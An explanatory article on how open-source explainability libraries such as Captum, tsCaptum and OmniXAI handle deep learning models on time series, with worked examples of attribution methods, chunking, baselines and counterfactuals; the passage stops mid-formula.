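# Open-source explainability libraries for deep learning and their coverage of time series

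## What explanation libraries do and why time series are harder

An explainability library is software that explains why a trained machine learning model gave a particular output for a given input. Programmers use these libraries mostly on deep learning models, because a deep network computes its answer from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for the answer by reading them. The main libraries are open source and run in Python. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* that researchers developed and tested most of the methods in these libraries on images. Work on text and tables came later.

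A time series is a set of numbers recorded in order over time, such as a heart recording, sensor readings or a share price. A computer represents it as a table of T time steps by N channels, where each channel is one of the quantities recorded. An electrocardiogram (ECG) commonly has 12 channels, one per lead, and each lead measures the heart's electrical activity from a different position. In *TSInterpret*, Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma (2023) write that general packages "find limited usage" on such data, which is why they wrote their own library. The gap matters most where a wrong answer can hurt someone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a doctor who cannot tell why a model flagged a heartbeat will struggle to oversee the model.

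### What goes in and what comes back

The user gives the library a trained model, an input and a choice of output to explain. For example, a network that sorts ECGs into healthy and diseased produces a score for each class, and an explanation concerns one of those scores at a time. The user also picks a method and its settings. Many libraries have a unified interface, which runs all their methods through one set of commands, so trying a second method takes only a small change to the code. These explanations are called post-hoc because the library computes them after training, without changing the model.

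An explanation library usually returns an attribution, a score for each input value that measures how much the value contributed to the output. For a time series, the scores form a table the same size as the input. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 500 readings a second yields 60,000 scores, positive where a reading raised the output and negative where it lowered it. That is too many numbers to read, so the library draws them as a heatmap over the signal. Some methods instead return an altered copy of the input that the model classifies differently.

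### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient-based methods compute attributions from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. The derivative for one input value measures how fast the output would change if that value changed slightly. Deep learning software already computes derivatives for training, so it can get them for every input value with only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

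Plain derivatives can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

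Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects derivatives along a route instead of at one point. The route starts at a baseline $x'$, the reference input (often all zeros) that stands for absent information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. The method averages the derivative over the route and multiplies it by the distance the value has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(r(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad r(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x$$

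Here $F$ is the model's output, $i$ indexes the input values, and $\partial_i F$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the $i$-th value. The point $r(\alpha)$ moves along the route from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. In the one-input network, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

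The method satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Some other methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), lack implementation invariance because they use finite differences in place of derivatives. Even with this property, attributions can still differ between libraries whose code for the method differs.

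For example, suppose one channel has the values $(2, 1, 3)$ over three time steps and the model is $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$, so the output is $2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$. With a zero baseline, $F(x') = 0$ and the route passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha, 3\alpha)$.

- The derivative for the first step is $x_3 = 3\alpha$, which averages 3/2 over the route. Multiplied by the distance 2, that gives 3.
- The derivative for the second step is always 1, and the distance is 1, which gives 1.
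- The derivative for the third step is $x_1 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1. Multiplied by the distance 3, that gives 3.

The attributions are $(3, 1, 3)$ and they sum to 7, as completeness requires. The product $x_1 x_3$ contributes 6, which is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

A real network has no simple formula to integrate, so a library adds up derivatives at evenly spaced points along the route. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off. With 20 points, their approximation gives 3.15, 1 and 3.15 for the attributions above, a total of 7.3. With 300 points, the total is 7.02.

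### Perturbation, Shapley values and LIME

Perturbation-based methods change or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They need no derivatives, so they work on any model that the user can run, but they require many more runs. The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one value or a block of values with the baseline and records the drop in the output. In the three-step example, setting the first step to zero lowers the output from 7 to 1, a drop of 6. Setting the third to zero also lowers it by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1. The drops add up to 13 for an output of 7 because the first and third steps affect the output only through their product, and occlusion attributes the full product to each of them.

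Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from a 1953 game theory result on how to share a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, proposed them as a common measure of feature importance. The method starts from the baseline, switches the input values on one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages over every possible order. In the example, $x_1$ adds 6 if $x_3$ is already on and nothing if it isn't. Each case covers half the orders, so $x_1$ gets 3. The full result is again $(3, 1, 3)$.

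The agreement with Integrated Gradients does not hold in general. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

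Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the input values, which means $2^d$ subsets for $d$ values. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 values, and an ECG has far more. Software therefore samples some of the orders in which input values can be added, or treats a whole stretch of signal as a single input value.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a simple approximation of the model near one input. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which parts were on, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients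 are the attributions.

LIME's best-known demonstration concerns a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Anyone who can read English can spot this problem immediately, but a similar problem in a time series would be harder to spot.

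### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered input, close to the original, that the model classifies differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because their income is £30,000, and would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. This tells the applicant what would have to change without explaining how the model works internally. Wachter et al. want the change to be as small as possible, but add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one.

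For a time series, the counterfactual is another time series, such as a heartbeat with one wave flattened that the model now classifies as healthy. Höllig and colleagues expect domain experts to find this more useful than an attribution, and data scientists to prefer gradient-based attributions. Good counterfactuals are hard to find because a series has hundreds or thousands of values that can all shift a little at once, whereas a loan application has only a handful of fields. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares counterfactual methods on an artificial dataset and reports that two of them, CoMTE and AB-CF, changed a large part of the original, while a third, M-CELS, failed in most cases to produce a valid counterfactual. The paper promotes a competing method, so its choice of cases deserves some caution.

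### Why text is the easier sequence

General libraries handle text well, and text is also a sequence, so order alone can't be what makes time series hard. The difference lies in the units. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of them mean something on their own. It is also normal to leave a word out of a sentence. Gradient-based methods can't do that, but they can approximate it by setting the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zeros. No real word has that embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues found it a good baseline because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

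Readers can also judge the result without special training. When the same group explained a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the explanation highlighted "how many" for questions with a numeric answer, as it should. It also highlighted the name "charles" for yes-or-no questions, which is clearly a quirk of the training data.

None of this applies to a series of numbers such as voltage readings. From here on, "time series" means numerical series, and a time-series-specific method is one designed for such data, not just one that can run on it.

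### What strains the methods on numerical series

**Neighbouring values depend on each other.** A single reading has almost no meaning. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height, 1.04, but belong to different waves of the beat. A cardiologist reads the waves, but a heatmap that marks "sample 137" as important leaves the reader to work out which wave it belongs to and why that wave would matter. Scores for single steps also tend to jump from one step to the next, and *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) describes gradient explanations of series as noisy and fragmented for this reason.

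Dependence between neighbouring readings also makes the methods' calculations less reliable. If two adjacent readings are nearly always equal in real recordings, hiding one produces a pair that was never in the training data, and the model's output on that pair may be close to arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey make this point about occlusion and the common form of Shapley values. Integrated Gradients has a milder version of this problem. With a zero baseline, every point on its path is the same series at a smaller scale, so $(2, 1, 3)$ becomes $(1, 0.5, 1.5)$ halfway along. *TIMING* (2025) argues that because the shape never changes, the method never tests how the model responds when the relation between a value and its neighbours breaks.

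**A masked value is rarely neutral.** A black image contains no object, but a flat ECG line at zero is a clinical finding, and a temperature of zero means a cold day. Zero is also often the average. The series in the UCR archive, a standard collection for testing classifiers, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so setting a reading to zero replaces it with a typical one. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) therefore tries a grid of constants between −2 and 2 as replacements. *CoLaX* (2026) instead draws a straight line across the masked stretch to avoid artificial spikes at its edges.

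The choice of baseline can change which time steps appear important. In the three-step example, suppose the average of the series, $(2, 2, 2)$, replaces the zero baseline. The output at the baseline is now 6, which leaves a difference of only 1 to divide among the steps, and the attributions become $(0, -1, 2)$. The first step had tied for the highest attribution and now gets zero, although the model and input are the same. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own baselines. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that a stretch of signal has no natural "off" state and that the filler often dominates the explanation. They have an interest in this claim because they propose a generator that fills the gap with plausible signal, but the three-step example supports it. A user who accepts a library's default baseline is also choosing a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

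**Channels interact, at the same moment or with a delay.** Cardiologists recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, by characteristic shapes in two leads, V1 and V6. In other data, a change in one channel may matter only because of an earlier event in another. Peter and colleagues observe that a heatmap can highlight both places but cannot show that they matter as a pair.

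General attribution methods struggle to identify which channels matter in a time series. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial tables of 50 time steps by 50 channels and planted the signal in known cells, which gave them a ground truth for which inputs determined the right answer. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, kept the models that classified more than 95% of cases correctly, and ran ten attribution methods on them using the Captum library. The methods often found the right time step but marked nearly every channel in it as important, regardless of what the channel contained. For LSTMs, a common recurrent design, masking the cells that the methods ranked highest did not reduce accuracy clearly more than masking random cells.

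The attribution methods are only part of the problem. When the group treated the same tables as images and trained an ordinary image network on them, the heatmaps did separate the informative channels from the rest. The model's architecture therefore has a large effect, and models built for time series seem to blur channels together. The group warns against concluding that everyone should turn series into images, since models often perform worse that way. The experiment is from 2020 and uses artificial data, but it remains the clearest evidence that a method with a good record on images can fail on a multichannel series.

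**The pattern may lie in frequency.** Speakers' voices in a recording differ largely in pitch, which is how fast the signal repeats. No single sample has a pitch, so an attribution over time steps is scattered across the peaks of the wave. A useful explanation has to assign scores to frequencies instead.

**Explanations must sometimes exclude later values.** Suppose a model updates a patient's risk score every hour overnight. An explanation of the 3 a.m. score should use only readings up to 3 a.m., because the model had no later ones when it produced the score. General methods process the whole table of readings at once and don't account for the time order of its columns, so the library or the user has to impose this restriction.

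**People cannot judge an explanation of a time series by looking at it.** This makes the other difficulties dangerous, because errors go unnoticed. Nearly anyone can see when a heatmap on a photograph of a dog highlights the grass instead of the dog. But a waveform of a spoken digit looks like noise even to an expert, and so does a heatmap on top of it. ECGs are a partial exception because cardiologists have agreed on names and meanings for the shapes, but it still takes a cardiologist to check the heatmap.

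A tidy heatmap on a raw signal is therefore very weak evidence of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, not how sensible it looks. Faithfulness has to be measured, ideally against ground truth like the signals Ismail and colleagues planted in their tables. Planted signals are still an imperfect test, because a model may need only some of the informative cells to reach the right answer. An explanation that leaves out the rest can then be faithful and still score badly.

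## Captum: general methods for any PyTorch model

Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch, one of the main Python frameworks for building neural networks. Several time series libraries run Captum's code internally, so its design also affects their users. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI explain in *Captum* that they wrote it because earlier libraries such as Alibi and InterpretML gave PyTorch models too little support. Facebook, now called Meta, still hosts the code. As of mid-2026 the latest release was 0.9.0, according to Captum's Python package index page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*.

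The 2020 Captum paper lists images, text, audio and video as supported inputs. Audio is a time series, but the paper's worked examples are film reviews, house prices and questions about photographs. Peter and colleagues classify Captum as a library without time series support. Captum will still run on a time series model, because its methods only need a PyTorch model and an input tensor.

### Inputs, layers and neurons

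Most of Captum's methods come in up to three versions. The basic version scores the input values by their contribution to the output. The layer version scores the neurons of a hidden layer by their contribution to the output, and the neuron version scores the input values by their contribution to one hidden neuron. For a network that classifies ECGs, a layer attribution could show which filters contributed most to a diagnosis, and a neuron attribution could show which stretch of signal activated one of those filters.

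The gradient-based methods include Saliency (plain derivatives), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The perturbation-based methods include Occlusion, LIME and two approximations of Shapley values, Shapley Value Sampling and KernelSHAP. The simplest perturbation-based method, Feature Ablation, hides one piece of the input at a time. A few methods still have requirements that come from image research, such as Grad-CAM, which makes sense only for convolutional networks.

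NoiseTunnel runs any of several methods on noisy copies of the input and combines the results, which smooths the scores. Captum also has methods that trace a prediction to influential training examples or to user-defined concepts, and two metrics for checking attributions, including infidelity. The developers retired its interactive viewer, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0.

### From a model to a set of scores

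The user first loads a trained model and switches it to evaluation mode, which turns off random elements such as dropout. The rest takes two commands:

```python
method = IntegratedGradients(model)
scores, delta = method.attribute(x, baselines=x0, target=0,
                                 return_convergence_delta=True)
```

The first command builds a method object from the model. The second applies it to the input `x`, with `x0` as the baseline and `target` as the index of the output to explain.

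Captum's documentation demonstrates this on a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, using a baseline of zeros. For the first test input, the scores are about −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007, which sum to −3.149. Readers can check this with the network's weights, which are all printed in the documentation. The output goes from 1 at the baseline to about −2.149 at the input, a change of −3.149.

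The second returned value, the convergence delta, is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. Here it is below one millionth. If it is large, the user can raise `n_steps`, the number of points at which Captum samples the derivatives. A small delta means the arithmetic is accurate, but it is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

The user can switch to DeepLIFT by changing the method name in the first command. On this network, DeepLIFT gives the same scores in less time, though Captum's version does not support every type of activation function. To explain a layer, the user picks `LayerConductance` and names the layer. The three hidden neurons then score 0, 0 and −3.086, so the whole effect passes through the third neuron. The delta is now 0.063, an error of about 2%. To explain a single neuron, the user picks `NeuronConductance` and gives the neuron's number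 as well as the layer. For the second hidden neuron, the middle input scores zero because its weight is zero.

If the user gives no baseline, Captum uses zeros. Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that the user must choose the baseline carefully, and suggest a black image, a white one or the average of the two for photographs, but according to the documentation, zeros can serve "for many tasks". Neither source includes advice on baselines for time series, where zero is often a meaningful reading.

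Captum also splits large jobs into pieces that fit in memory and spreads them over several GPUs. In the 2020 paper's test on a photograph, Feature Ablation took 140 seconds on one GPU and 22 on eight. Integrated Gradients, with an unusually high 2,990 steps, took 42 seconds on one and 15 on eight.

### Feature masks

Captum's perturbation-based methods hide parts of the input, and the user can supply a feature mask to choose which values are hidden together. The mask is an array of integers with the same shape as the input, and input values with the same integer form a group. Captum replaces the whole group with the baseline at once, computes one score for it and assigns that score to every position in the group. In a photograph, a group might be a patch of similar pixels. Without a mask, each number in the input is its own group.

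For the earlier three-step series $(2, 1, 3)$, the model $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$ outputs 7. The mask $(0, 0, 1)$ puts the first two steps in one group and the third in another. Hiding the first group lowers the output from 7 to 0, and hiding the second lowers it from 7 to 1, so Feature Ablation returns $(7, 7, 6)$. The first two steps share a score because they are hidden together. The mask also reduces computation, because Feature Ablation runs the model once per group instead of once per value.

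Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) point out in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* that gradient-based methods cannot hide a group of inputs together, which they consider a drawback for time series. A user can still add up the Integrated Gradients scores over a stretch of signal, and completeness makes the sum meaningful. But the sum doesn't measure how the model's output changes when only that stretch is missing.

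### Language models: a sequence that Captum does serve

Captum has dedicated tools for only one kind of sequential data, text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes those added in version 0.7. The user supplies a prompt and a continuation and asks which parts of the prompt made the continuation likely. Captum removes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures the change in the continuation's log-probability, either for the whole continuation or for each of its tokens.

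The user can define the parts as tokens, words or slots in a template. In a prompt about a nurse named Anna from Leeds, the name, job and city could be three slots. The user can also supply realistic replacements, so that "Leeds" is replaced with "York" instead of being left blank. "Anna" and a later "she" can be grouped so that they change together.

Heart recordings require the same kind of tools. These would group the signal into waves or beats and replace each group with a plausible stretch of signal, and they would have to change some leads together. Captum has no such tools for numerical series, so users have to build the groups and replacements by hand.

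### What happens to a time series

PyTorch stores a recording with 12 channels and 1,000 time steps as a tensor, a block of numbers whose axes have sizes but no names. Convolutional networks in PyTorch expect the channel axis before the time axis, while recurrent networks usually take time first. Captum accepts whichever order the model does. Its calculations don't depend on which axis is time or on which readings are consecutive.

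By default, Feature Ablation hides the 12,000 readings one at a time. Setting a single reading to zero cuts a one-step notch into an otherwise smooth curve. If a model responds to broad shapes, its output will barely change, so every reading in an important wave may score close to zero. The output of a model that responds to sharp edges may change a lot, but because of the notch rather than the loss of the wave.

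Serramazza and colleagues tested how this affects the scores on artificial series with 8 channels and 500 steps. In two of the channels, 100 consecutive steps carried the signal that determined the class, so 200 of the 4,000 values were informative. The researchers measured average precision, which is high when the informative values get the top scores. Random scores reached 0.052. KernelSHAP, hiding single values, did no better than random on any of the four models they tried. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula with one coefficient per input, and it probably had far too few runs to fit 4,000 coefficients.

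A mask solves the problem of isolated values only if the user groups values along the intended axis. Ten neighbouring numbers along the last axis are ten moments in one lead if channels come first, but ten leads at one moment if time comes first. Both are valid groups, so Captum raises no error if the user picks the wrong one. Its only function made for time series, which plots scores over a signal, has a `channels_last` setting to specify the axis order. The explanation methods have no such setting, nor one that excludes later readings from the explanation of an earlier output.

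Other developers have added the missing information in their own software. NeuralForecast, Nixtla's forecasting library, uses Captum for its explanations and lets users choose which series and forecast steps to explain. The feature is in beta and supports only univariate models.

### tsCaptum: cutting each channel into chunks

tsCaptum is a small library that builds the groups for the user. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, who work at University College Dublin, released it in 2024. Peter and colleagues count five methods in it, all wrapped from Captum and none designed for time series. What tsCaptum adds is chunking, which divides each channel into stretches of equal length and treats each stretch as one feature.

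tsCaptum's interface resembles Captum's. In the examples in *A Captum wrapper for Time Series XAI*, the user builds an explainer from a classifier, then calls `explain` with the samples, their labels, a baseline and `n_segments`, the number of chunks per channel. Both examples use ten chunks and a baseline of zero. tsCaptum groups the time points into chunks, but the user chooses the baseline.

It also works with classifiers from scikit-learn, aeon and sktime, three libraries outside PyTorch. This matters because some of the best time series classifiers are not neural networks. Classifiers in the ROCKET family, for instance, pass the series through many random filters and feed the results to a linear classifier. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses only perturbation-based methods because gradient-based ones cannot explain MultiRocket, a member of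 that family.

A recording with 12 channels and 1,000 steps has 12,000 inputs. Cutting each channel into ten chunks reduces these to 120 features. Feature Ablation then needs 120 altered runs of the model instead of 12,000. Shapley Value Sampling, which tries 25 random orders by default, needs 3,000 runs instead of 300,000. Exact Shapley values are still infeasible to compute with 120 features.

tsCaptum is a much smaller project than Captum. When Peter and colleagues surveyed GitHub in December 2025, its repository had ten stars and its last update dated from November 2024.

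### How well chunking works

The Dublin group tested chunking on the same artificial series, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 chunks per channel, and averaged the results. For Shapley Value Sampling, three of the four models gave these figures:

| Model | Time, single values | Time, chunks | Average precision, single values | Average precision, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran (transformer) | 6.3 hours | 7.3 minutes | 0.194 | 0.457 |
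| MiniRocket (random filters) | 17 hours | 20 minutes | 0.088 | 0.477 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 27 minutes | 32 seconds | 0.175 | 0.544 |

Chunking made the method about 50 times faster and far more precise. The test suits chunking, though, because the planted signal is an unbroken block of 100 steps, the same length as each of the five chunks per channel. A signal made of brief, scattered events would be a harder case.

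The paper also measures ROC-AUC, the chance that a random informative value outscores a random uninformative one. The text reports that chunking improved ROC-AUC every time, but the tables show a fall from 0.660 to 0.609 for Feature Ablation on ConvTran. The highest ROC-AUC in the experiment, 0.914, came from dCAM, a method designed for time series that Captum does not include. No chunked method scored above 0.761. However, dCAM works only on certain convolutional networks, and chunked Shapley values had higher average precision on the same model, 0.584 against dCAM's 0.396.

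On real recordings of people jumping and lifting weights, nobody knows in advance which readings are informative, so the group corrupted the readings with the highest scores and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Across four models and two datasets, chunking lowered the result for Shapley Value Sampling in five cases and raised it in three. Most of the differences were small, so the benefit of chunking on real data is mainly speed. With ConvTran on the jumping data, chunking cut the time from 5.3 minutes to 17 seconds, while the result fell from 0.777 to 0.741.

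The tests provide little evidence about ECGs. The group had an ECG dataset but moved its results to an appendix because simple linear classifiers that ignore the order of the readings reached 94.9% accuracy on it, compared with 96.7% for the best model. They also tried chunks that spanned all the channels at once, which gave poor results.

### Where to cut, and what a chunk hides

Equal chunks ignore the shape of the signal, so a cut can fall in the middle of a wave. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares them with seven algorithms that look for natural boundaries, such as points where the average level shifts. Across five datasets and four classifiers, equal chunks usually did as well or better, and finding their boundaries takes no computation. The clearest exception was a set of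 star brightness records with 4,767 readings each, where some algorithms produced very uneven chunks and the ranking depended on how the team scored the explanations. Two of the researchers also wrote tsCaptum, which uses equal chunks, but the team has published its code and data.

The paper also concludes that the number of chunks matters more than where the cuts fall. This is plausible, but its comparisons vary where the cuts fall and provide little evidence about the effect of the number of chunks.

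The same team compared a baseline of zeros with the average of the training series and found that the choice usually made little difference. For MiniRocket on two of the datasets, the average did better on one measure of quality, but zeros did better on a different measure for one of those datasets. These results don't support a simple rule for choosing a baseline.

Chunked scores also need care when read step by step. In the three-step example, if the first two steps form one chunk, the chunk's Shapley value is 4 and the third step's is 3, for a total of 7, the model's output. Repeating the chunk's score at each of its steps gives $(4, 4, 3)$ and a total of 11. Papadeas and colleagues propose dividing each chunk's score by its length, which gives $(2, 2, 3)$ and restores the total. This leaves the ranking unchanged if all chunks have the same length. Otherwise, it keeps a long chunk from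 looking important at every step merely because it is long.

Dividing a chunk's score among its steps cannot recover how much each step contributed. The Shapley values for single steps were $(3, 1, 3)$, so the first step contributed three times as much as the second, but the chunk's score does not show this difference. Opposite effects within a chunk can also cancel out. If one half raises the output by 5 and the other half lowers it by 5, the chunk may score zero even though the model relies on both halves.

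Dividing each ECG lead into ten chunks loses important detail. If the 1,000 steps cover ten seconds, each chunk lasts one second, about one heartbeat. The explanation can then show which beat in which lead mattered, but not which wave within the beat, and cardiologists read the individual waves. Chunks of a tenth of a second would come much closer to single waves, but they would raise the number of features from 120 to 1,200 and require ten times as many model runs.

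## OmniXAI and PnPXAI: one interface for several kinds of data

Captum runs on any block of numbers a PyTorch model accepts, whether it holds a photograph or a heartbeat. With OmniXAI, an open-source library from the software company Salesforce, the user must first state the kind of data. Yang, Le and colleagues (2022) designed it as a single library for tables, images, text and time series. It also accepts more kinds of model than Captum, including TensorFlow networks, scikit-learn models and any other function that returns a prediction. PnPXAI (2025), from a team at the South Korean university KAIST, also selects the explanation methods automatically. Both libraries list time series as supported data, but they rely mostly on methods developed for other data.

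### How OmniXAI is built

OmniXAI has a separate data class for each kind of data. For time series, the user builds a `Timeseries` object from a pandas dataframe (a table with labelled rows and columns), with timestamps as row labels and one column per channel. This format specifies which axis is time, so a user is less likely to mix up time steps and channels than in Captum.

Few models accept such an object directly, so the user supplies a preprocessing function that converts it into the model's inputs. If necessary, the user also supplies a postprocessing function that converts the outputs, for example from raw scores into class probabilities. The explanation can then refer to the original data rather than the converted version.

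Four classes create the explanation methods: `TabularExplainer`, `VisionExplainer` for images, `NLPExplainer` for text and `TimeseriesExplainer`. The user passes one of these classes a list of method names, such as "shap" and "lime", and the class sets up those methods together. It also detects whether each method explains a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and calls it accordingly.

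The results come back as explanation objects. One type stores an input with its attributions, and another stores it with its counterfactual. Every type has the same three plotting commands, which draw static, interactive or notebook figures. A browser dashboard can show all the explanations of an input side by side.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate the dashboard on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person with a low predicted income, LIME and SHAP both point to an 18-hour working week and a lack of capital gains. According to MACE, a counterfactual method, the prediction would flip if capital gains rose from 0 to 6,249. The team recommends running several methods on a decision like this, partly because it is harder to manipulate a model so that every method gives a misleading explanation.

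This advice is difficult to follow for time series. The table of methods and features on *OmniXAI*'s PyPI page has 25 rows, but SHAP and counterfactuals are the only explanation methods ticked for time series. LIME and Integrated Gradients cover the other three kinds of data. A user with tabular data can check SHAP against LIME, but SHAP and MACE, the counterfactual method, explain different things about a series, so agreement between them is harder to define. The table also lists no gradient-based methods for time series. `TimeseriesExplainer` accepts a PyTorch network but only runs it, without using its derivatives.

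### A time series example

Salesforce's tutorials use an artificial series with one channel and 10,000 readings, five minutes apart. The first 9,150 readings are the training data, and the next 150, which cover twelve and a half hours, are the window to explain. The model is a short function that returns the share of a window's readings that exceed the 90th percentile of the training data.

With the data and the detector ready, the rest is short:

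```python
explainer = TimeseriesExplainer(
    explainers=["shap", "mace"], mode="anomaly_detection",
    data=train, model=detector,
    params={"mace": {"threshold": 0.001}})
results = explainer.explain(window)
Dashboard(instances=window, local_explanations=results).show()
```

The first command specifies the methods, the task, the training data and the model. The `params` setting gives MACE the score above which a window counts as anomalous. The second command computes both explanations, and the third opens the dashboard. SHAP's scores and MACE's altered series each appear as a dashed line over the signal. In the 2022 paper's version of this example, MACE indicates that the window would count as normal if the readings between 20:00 and midnight were around 2.0.

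The example shows how to use the interface, but it is a weak test of the explanations. A single reading above the threshold gives a score of 1/150, or about 0.0067, which exceeds the cutoff of 0.001. An average stretch of training data contains 15 such readings, so the detector would probably flag most ordinary windows as anomalies. The detector also ignores the order of the readings, so shuffling a window would leave its score unchanged. The example therefore gives no evidence about how well either method explains a model that depends on the shape of a signal.

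### How SHAP treats a window of values

According to Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.timeseries.agnostic package* documentation, OmniXAI's SHAP explainer for time series wraps `KernelExplainer`, a class from the original SHAP library. `KernelExplainer` takes a table in which each row is a sample and each column is a feature, so a window of 150 readings has to become a single row with 150 columns. A window with several channels needs a column for each reading in each channel.

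The calculation then goes as follows:

1. `KernelExplainer` picks a random set of readings to keep and treats the rest as hidden.
2. It fills each hidden position with the reading at the same position in a reference window, and repeats this for every reference window.
3. The model scores all the altered windows, and `KernelExplainer` averages the results.
4. After many such rounds, it fits a weighted linear formula that predicts the score from which readings were kept. The coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

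The reference windows come from the training data. In *predict_function for time series forecasting*, a question on the project's GitHub page, simelise reported that the explainer passed the model 100 windows, each as long as the test window. This fits how `KernelExplainer` starts, by running the model on the reference data to find its average output. Explanations also take a lot of computation, because with 100 reference windows and 1,000 random sets of readings, the model has to score 100,000 windows to explain one.

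The correct Shapley values for the tutorial's detector can be worked out by hand, because each reading affects the score independently of the others. A reading above the threshold adds 1/150 to the score, whereas a reference reading adds a tenth of that on average. The Shapley value of a high reading is therefore $(1 - 0.1)/150 = 0.006$, and that of any other reading is $-0.1/150$, or about $-0.0007$. All high readings have the same Shapley value, however far above the threshold they are and wherever they occur.

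Real readings are a better filler than zeros, but they can still combine into an unrealistic series. For example, if the series is an outdoor temperature and the reference windows start at different hours of the day, SHAP might replace a hidden 3 a.m. reading with one from 3 p.m. while the readings on either side stay at their night-time level. A model sensitive to sudden jumps would react, and SHAP would attribute that reaction to the hidden reading.

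The explainer treats the columns as an unordered set, so the timestamps serve only to label the result. *Shap Explainer for SKLearnModels* describes a further limit of the SHAP explainer in the forecasting library Darts, which misses any indirect influence that an earlier value has on the forecast by changing later values. If a cold night raises electricity demand at 6 a.m., and the model predicts noon demand from the 6 a.m. figure, the explainer credits the 6 a.m. figure. This correctly describes the model, which receives only the numbers in its input, but a reader could easily mistake it for an explanation of what caused the demand.

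Long windows are also a problem. KernelSHAP did no better than random in the Dublin group's test on 4,000 single readings. A window of 150 readings is far easier, but one second of a 12-lead ECG has 6,000 at 500 readings per lead. Salesforce documents no setting that groups readings into chunks as tsCaptum does, so the user can only shorten the window, downsample the readings or increase the number of KernelSHAP samples.

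### MACE and a simpler counterfactual search

MACE (model-agnostic counterfactual explanation) is designed to find counterfactuals for black-box models whose features can take many values. Some of its developers also worked on OmniXAI. The version for tabular data handles both categorical features, such as occupation, and continuous ones, such as income.

Salesforce's *omnixai.explainers.timeseries.counterfactual package* documentation describes a counterfactual method designed for time series. Its settings include a learning rate, a batch size and a number of steps for reinforcement learning, which is guided trial and error. A search of this kind runs the model on batches of altered series and moves towards changes that bring the score below the threshold. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a detector with no useful derivatives.

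The table version has a setting that keeps chosen features fixed. In the census example, Yang and colleagues use it to stop MACE from proposing that a person change sex or race. The documented settings for time series include no equivalent, so a cardiologist could not ask for a counterfactual that leaves one lead unchanged, and an engineer could not restrict the changes to the last hour.

OmniXAI also contains a basic counterfactual explainer for time series, which the 2022 paper does not mention. It flattens the series into one long list and looks for an altered series $x'$ that minimises, in outline,

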